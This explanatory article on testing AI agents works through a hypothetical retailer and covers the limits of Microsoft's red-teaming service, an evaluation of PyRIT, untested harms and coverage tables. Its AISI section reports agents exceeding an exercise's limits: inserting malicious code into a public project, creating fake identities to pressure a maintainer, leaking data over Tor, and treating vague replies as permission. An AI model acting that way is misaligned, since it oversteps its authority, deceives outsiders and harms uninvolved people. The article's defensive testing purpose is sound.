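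An agent of this kind could still help the retailer. If the operator explained that the shop feared losing a £2,000 sofa to a thief, the agent might suggest an attack through email that the retailer had not considered. But it can only work towards the goals it receives, so the retailer still has to identify the theft as a risk. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with that of experts. A fair comparison would give both the same target, goals and budget. Reviewers would then check the faults each side found without knowing which attacks came from the agent.

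## What deployers leave untested

A retailer may know that a thief could use its AI agent to redirect a £2,000 sofa and still have no test for it. The red-teaming tool may not work with the function the agent uses to change addresses, or the test copy of the website may lack whatever makes the theft possible on the live one. Other tests are missing because the failure involves no attacker and the tool only writes attacks, or because nobody thought of the harm. Each cause needs a different fix, so the retailer should record why each test is missing.

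### What the tool cannot reach

Microsoft publishes a support matrix for its AI Red Teaming Agent, a table of the agents and tools that a run can handle. In December 2025, Microsoft gave these entries:

| Agent or tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Prompt agents and container agents hosted on Foundry | Supported |
| Workflow agents | Not supported |
| Agents hosted outside Foundry | Not supported |
| Azure tool calls | Supported |
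| Non-Azure tools | Not supported |
| Function calls | Not supported |
| Browser automation and computer use | Not supported |
| Calls to connected agents | Not supported |

The exclusion of function calls could matter most to the retailer. In a function call, the model names one of the deployer's own functions, such as "issue refund", and the deployer's program carries it out. This is an obvious way to connect an agent to a private order system, so the exclusion could leave most of the retailer's tools untested.

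Microsoft doesn't explain what happens when the agent calls an unsupported tool during a run. If the call fails, the grader may find no deletion and mark the attack as failed. The retailer can check for this by asking the agent to do something it should do, such as deleting a fictitious account after a proper warning and clear confirmation. If that deletion doesn't go through in the same set-up, the failed attacks are not evidence that the agent is safe.

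Microsoft's May 2026 instructions still limit agent targets to prompt and container agents on Foundry. They don't repeat the list of tools, so it is unclear whether the service now supports function calls. The platform itself offers agents more tools than the December matrix covered. In June 2026, Microsoft listed memory, custom functions and Model Context Protocol servers among the tools an agent can use.

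Microsoft's documentation is less clear about the limit on conversation length. In July 2025, Microsoft said the software supported only single-turn interactions. By December, its list of attack strategies included two multi-turn ones, but the same page described the tests for prohibited actions and data leaks as single-turn and English-only. The May 2026 sample code specifies five turns, but this is weak evidence that Microsoft has since lifted the limit, because the November 2025 sample also specified five and the December page still stated the limit. Users can check by counting the agent's replies in each conversation in the results of one run.

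Other products may cover what this one doesn't. Palo Alto Networks' *Enhanced AI Red Teaming for AI Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes tests for tool misuse and for systems with several agents. In April, Palo Alto Networks (2026) added a direct connection to agents built in Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product. Both are the vendor's claims about its own software. The retailer could also write a script that sends chat messages to its test copy and then reads the order system's records. This would not depend on which systems a vendor supports.

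### What the test environment removes

Even a supported agent is tested on simpler data than it would handle in a shop. Microsoft's runs use invented data, which the company says does not represent real data. A set of 20 fictitious customers probably won't include two people called J. Smith in the same street, or a driver's note that contradicts the order record. An agent that handles the test records correctly might still send one J. Smith the other's invoice once deployed.

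Because Microsoft's mock tools don't simulate actions, they also leave out the ways real actions can go wrong. If the retailer's payment system issues a refund but takes too long to confirm it, the agent may assume the payment failed and try again, refunding the customer twice. A mock tool that always responds immediately would not reveal this error.

Microsoft also limits how adversarial its attacks are, because it has no completely locked-down environment for these runs and wants to avoid effects on the real world. Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves this way. In June 2026, Microsoft still listed this limitation for the older version of Foundry, along with the limitations involving mock tools and invented data.

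The test for leaks of sensitive data excludes leaks from memory. For example, a couple might share an account with the retailer. One of them asks the agent about a desk for the other's birthday, and a week later the agent mentions the desk to the partner whose birthday it is. To find this fault, a tester needs to hold two conversations with the agent's memory switched on, leaving enough time between them for the software to store something.

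Long tasks can fail in ways that a five-turn test won't show. If the retailer asks its agent to work through 400 late deliveries overnight, the software may replace earlier parts of the record with a summary to make room. If the summary omits the rule about confirming emails to strangers, the agent may follow the rule for the first 50 deliveries and break it for the rest.

### Simulated roles and real permissions

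PyRIT can reach more systems than Microsoft's hosted service, but by default it captures mostly text. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, examines how well the toolkit suits agents. The evaluators installed PyRIT in an isolated environment, connected it to GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI services, and compared its features with the needs set out in the association's guide, which has 12 categories of threat. The listed targets were models, and none was a working agent.

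The Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation found that PyRIT strongly supports sending prompts in bulk, converting them, holding multi-turn conversations, and grading and storing the replies. PyRIT can therefore simulate someone who claims a new role, invents a past agreement or gradually changes the agent's goal. But it cannot natively observe the tool calls that follow, track the agent's internal state, or test several agents working together. The Alliance rates PyRIT's support at 80% for testing an agent's responses to prompts and 40% for checking the agent as a system. It doesn't show how it calculated these figures, so they are best read as impressions.

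An appendix gives figures for two tests of 20 prompts each. The tool misuse test shows no successful attacks and the memory poisoning test shows one, with one ambiguous reply in each. These figures are probably illustrative, because they appear under "Expected Output Format", the document's next step is to execute the tests, and the grader may answer only yes or no, which leaves no way to record an ambiguous reply. Even real results from 20 prompts would not prove much. The association's target is a success rate below 5%, and a tester would need 59 failed attacks in a row to support that with 95% confidence.

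Despite its name, the memory test also doesn't cover what an agent has stored from previous conversations. Each prompt is a single message, and most make a false claim about the model's earlier instructions or permissions. A model could reject every such claim in a chat and still trust the same words in its own stored notes.

The Cloud Security Alliance calls the roles and permissions in these tests "simulated constructs rather than enforced system controls". Suppose a test message tells the retailer's model that the customer is now a manager, and the model agrees to refund £200. The customer's role hasn't changed in any system, so the order system on the live website might reject the refund, in which case the test overstates the danger. It is worse for a test to understate the danger. If the model refuses all 20 such messages but the order system pays whatever the agent requests, a differently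 worded message might cost the shop £200.

An engineer can test the access control without the model by sending the test order system a £200 refund request under the agent's own login, with no approval on record, and checking whether it pays. Ordinary software usually gives the same answer every time, so a few attempts per rule are enough. PyRIT is still useful for testing how easily someone can talk the model into making the request. The evaluation suggests connecting it to simulated tools or to the agent's own logs, so that a tester can see both whether the model makes the request and whether the access control blocks it.

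### Failures without an attacker

Microsoft's runs include only adversarial users, but an agent can also act wrongly when nobody is attacking it. A customer might mistype an order number, and the agent opens the matching order, which belongs to someone else. Another might write "please close this", meaning a complaint, and the agent starts to delete the account. To test for these errors, a tester has to write such conversations or take them from real use.

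Rare mistakes are hard to find by testing ordinary conversations. Suppose the agent opens the wrong customer's order in one of every 2,000 ordinary conversations. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month would have about five such cases. A test of 100 ordinary conversations would have a 5% chance of finding at least one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 6,000 conversations.

Checking real conversations after release may be a more practical way to find rare mistakes. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a way to grade traces (records of what an agent did in production), including those from agents on other companies' platforms. Grading traces partly fills the gap left by attack-only runs, but it finds mistakes only after they have affected a customer.

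#### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Agents can also exceed their task without being prompted to. The most detailed account from 2026 is the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. Of these runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5, 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining 44 were split among five other models.

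AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. It did not specifically tell the agents to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits.

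In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and says it can't yet be certain how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

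These figures amount to 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They are not failure rates for agents in ordinary use, because the public versions have their filters on. The runs also influenced one another, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused.

#### Which test could have caught it

A scan for harmful content would probably have missed this behaviour, because it works by requesting forbidden text, and nobody requested the deception. A prohibited-action test comes closer to catching it, if someone has listed contact with outsiders as forbidden. But that test works by trying to get the agent to take the forbidden action, and an agent that refuses a request to deceive a stranger might still deceive one when its own task stalls.

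Asking the model about its intentions would not have settled the matter. AISI later recreated the situation and, in some trials, asked Mythos 5 whether going ahead would be harmful. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model would say yes and then attack anyway. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise did not reduce the rate of attacks.

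A better test would give the agent a legitimate task that is very hard or impossible. The agent would work on it for many steps in a sealed environment with a simulated outside world, and the tester would record every unauthorised action. Microsoft's task adherence test also looks for such actions, in ordinary as well as hostile cases, but its mock tools give an agent little opportunity to take them.

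AISI has since built simulated tests from earlier incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in these tests, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off completed an attack on outside software 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to list what was in scope.

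Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A retailer that uses a stand-in for the manager in its refund tests should therefore have the stand-in give some vague answers as well as approvals and refusals.

Anthropic replayed the incident by restarting models from a chosen point in the original record. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Replays are good for comparing models on a known fault, but nobody could have run this one before the incident. AISI calls finding new kinds of failure an open technical question. It adds that its simulated results may differ from real behaviour because a model may notice signs that its surroundings are artificial.

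AISI discovered the fault in July, when its security systems flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI can now resume most of its evaluation work.

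The retailer's agent has no web browser, so it could not do most of what Mythos 5 did, but it can send email. A tester could divert its outgoing mail to a test mailbox and ask it to get a replacement leg for a discontinued sofa by Friday. The agent should report that the part is unavailable. It might instead pose as an injured customer in an email to the manufacturer, or issue a refund that nobody requested to close the case. The tester would detect either action by reading the mailbox and the refund records.

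### Harms missing from the list

The retailer's delivery records include the driver's mobile number, which staff use when a van is late. A customer asks the agent how to reach the driver, and the agent gives out the number. The software can test for this behaviour, and a single question could reproduce it in the test copy. The test is missing only because the person who wrote the taxonomy considered customers' privacy and forgot the drivers'.

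Deployers can easily overlook people outside the conversation. The targets in AISI's incident included maintainers of software projects who had no part in the exercise. For a shop, the people affected could be drivers, neighbours, suppliers or the recipient of a gift. For every field the agent can read and every system it can change, the retailer could ask who would suffer if the agent misused it. The delivery team would probably recognise the phone number as a risk before the engineers did.

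Past incidents are another source of entries. AISI found them valuable for assessing models, and a shop has its own, such as complaints, mistaken refunds and calls from annoyed suppliers. Many will predate the agent, but an agent that takes over a clerk's work can repeat the clerk's mistakes.

### A coverage table for the retailer

If the retailer builds its coverage table from the risk categories in the newer version of Microsoft's Foundry, the table will have ten rows, seven for content and three for agents. After running the service in every category, the retailer could mark all ten rows "tested".

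The next table starts from the deployment and assumes that the retailer hosts its agent on Foundry. Order lookup and email are Azure tools there, and the other three are custom functions that the service can't call. The retailer has run the service in English and used its own script to test account deletion.

| Behaviour | Route | Configuration | Tested? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes hateful or violent text | Customer's message in English | Same filters as the live website | Yes | On the service's menu |
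| Deletes an account without warning | Customer's message, plain or reversed | Test copy, current model | Yes | The retailer wrote a script |
| Emails a customer's details to a stranger | Instruction hidden in an email | Invented customer data | Partly | The grader recognises account numbers but not delivery times |
| Redirects a paid order | Thief's lies over several messages | Live approval rules | No | The service can't call the address function |
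| Pays a refund twice | Ordinary request | Slow payment system | No | Mock tools don't simulate delays in payment |
| Opens another customer's order | Mistyped order number | Realistic order records | No | The service sends only attacks |
| Spoils a birthday surprise | Second person on a shared account | Memory switched on | No | The leak test excludes memory |
| Emails another customer's details | Request in Polish | Live instructions and tools | No | The service tests agents only in English |
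| Gives out a driver's number | Ordinary question | Real layout of delivery records | No | Nobody listed it |
| Says a tall bookcase needs no fixing | Ordinary question | Live instructions and filters | No | No objective or grading rule |

The service accounts for one complete row and part of another. Neither table gives a percentage of coverage, because that figure would change if the retailer merged the rows on email or split the one on refunds. The second table is more useful because it shows what the retailer needs next: a different tool for the redirected order, a slower mock for the double refund, a second language for the request in Polish, and a conversation with the delivery team about the phone number.

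The configuration column also shows when a result is out of date. If the retailer changes the model, the "Yes" for account deletion applies only to the old agent, and somebody has to run the script again.

### What it costs to fill the gaps

Microsoft's *Configure AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry* rates the effort of setting up the service as "Medium". This rating covers configuring the attacks and interpreting the results, but the retailer must do extra work for everything the service leaves out. The time this takes varies widely from row to row. Asking the agent 20 times for the driver's number might take half an hour, while building a convincing simulation of suppliers, couriers and customers could take weeks.

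A rough estimate of the loss can help set priorities. Suppose the retailer pays 300 refunds a month, averaging £30, and the payment system confirms 2% of them late. If the agent issues each of those refunds twice, the retailer loses £180 a month. Adding a delay to the mock payment system might take an engineer half a day, so the test would soon pay for itself. A wrong answer about a bookcase may be much rarer, but it could kill a child, so the retailer should test for it whatever the estimated loss.

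Removing a danger can take less work than testing for it. The retailer could hide drivers' numbers from the agent and have the payment system reject a second refund for the same item. The engineers would still have to check both controls, but they would not need to try dozens of ways of persuading the model. AISI similarly concluded about its own exercises that containment should not depend on the model staying within its limits.

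No set of tests is complete, and a longer table creates more work, so a manager has to stop somewhere. Derczynski and colleagues accept that a fixed plan of prompts covers a limited part of what a model might receive, which is why garak includes an attacking model that adapts to the replies. But the need to stop somewhere doesn't make the vendor's menu the right place to stop. With the table, the manager can decide to leave the request in Polish until next quarter because few customers write in Polish, and can record who made that decision, rather than have the shop accept the same risk without anyone considering it.

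For failures that aren't in the table, the retailer has to rely on limits and alarms that work whatever the cause. It could set an alarm for more than 50 emails to one address in an hour. If the agent sent its 3,000 replies to the holidaymaker's mailbox evenly over ten hours, the alarm would go off after about ten minutes.
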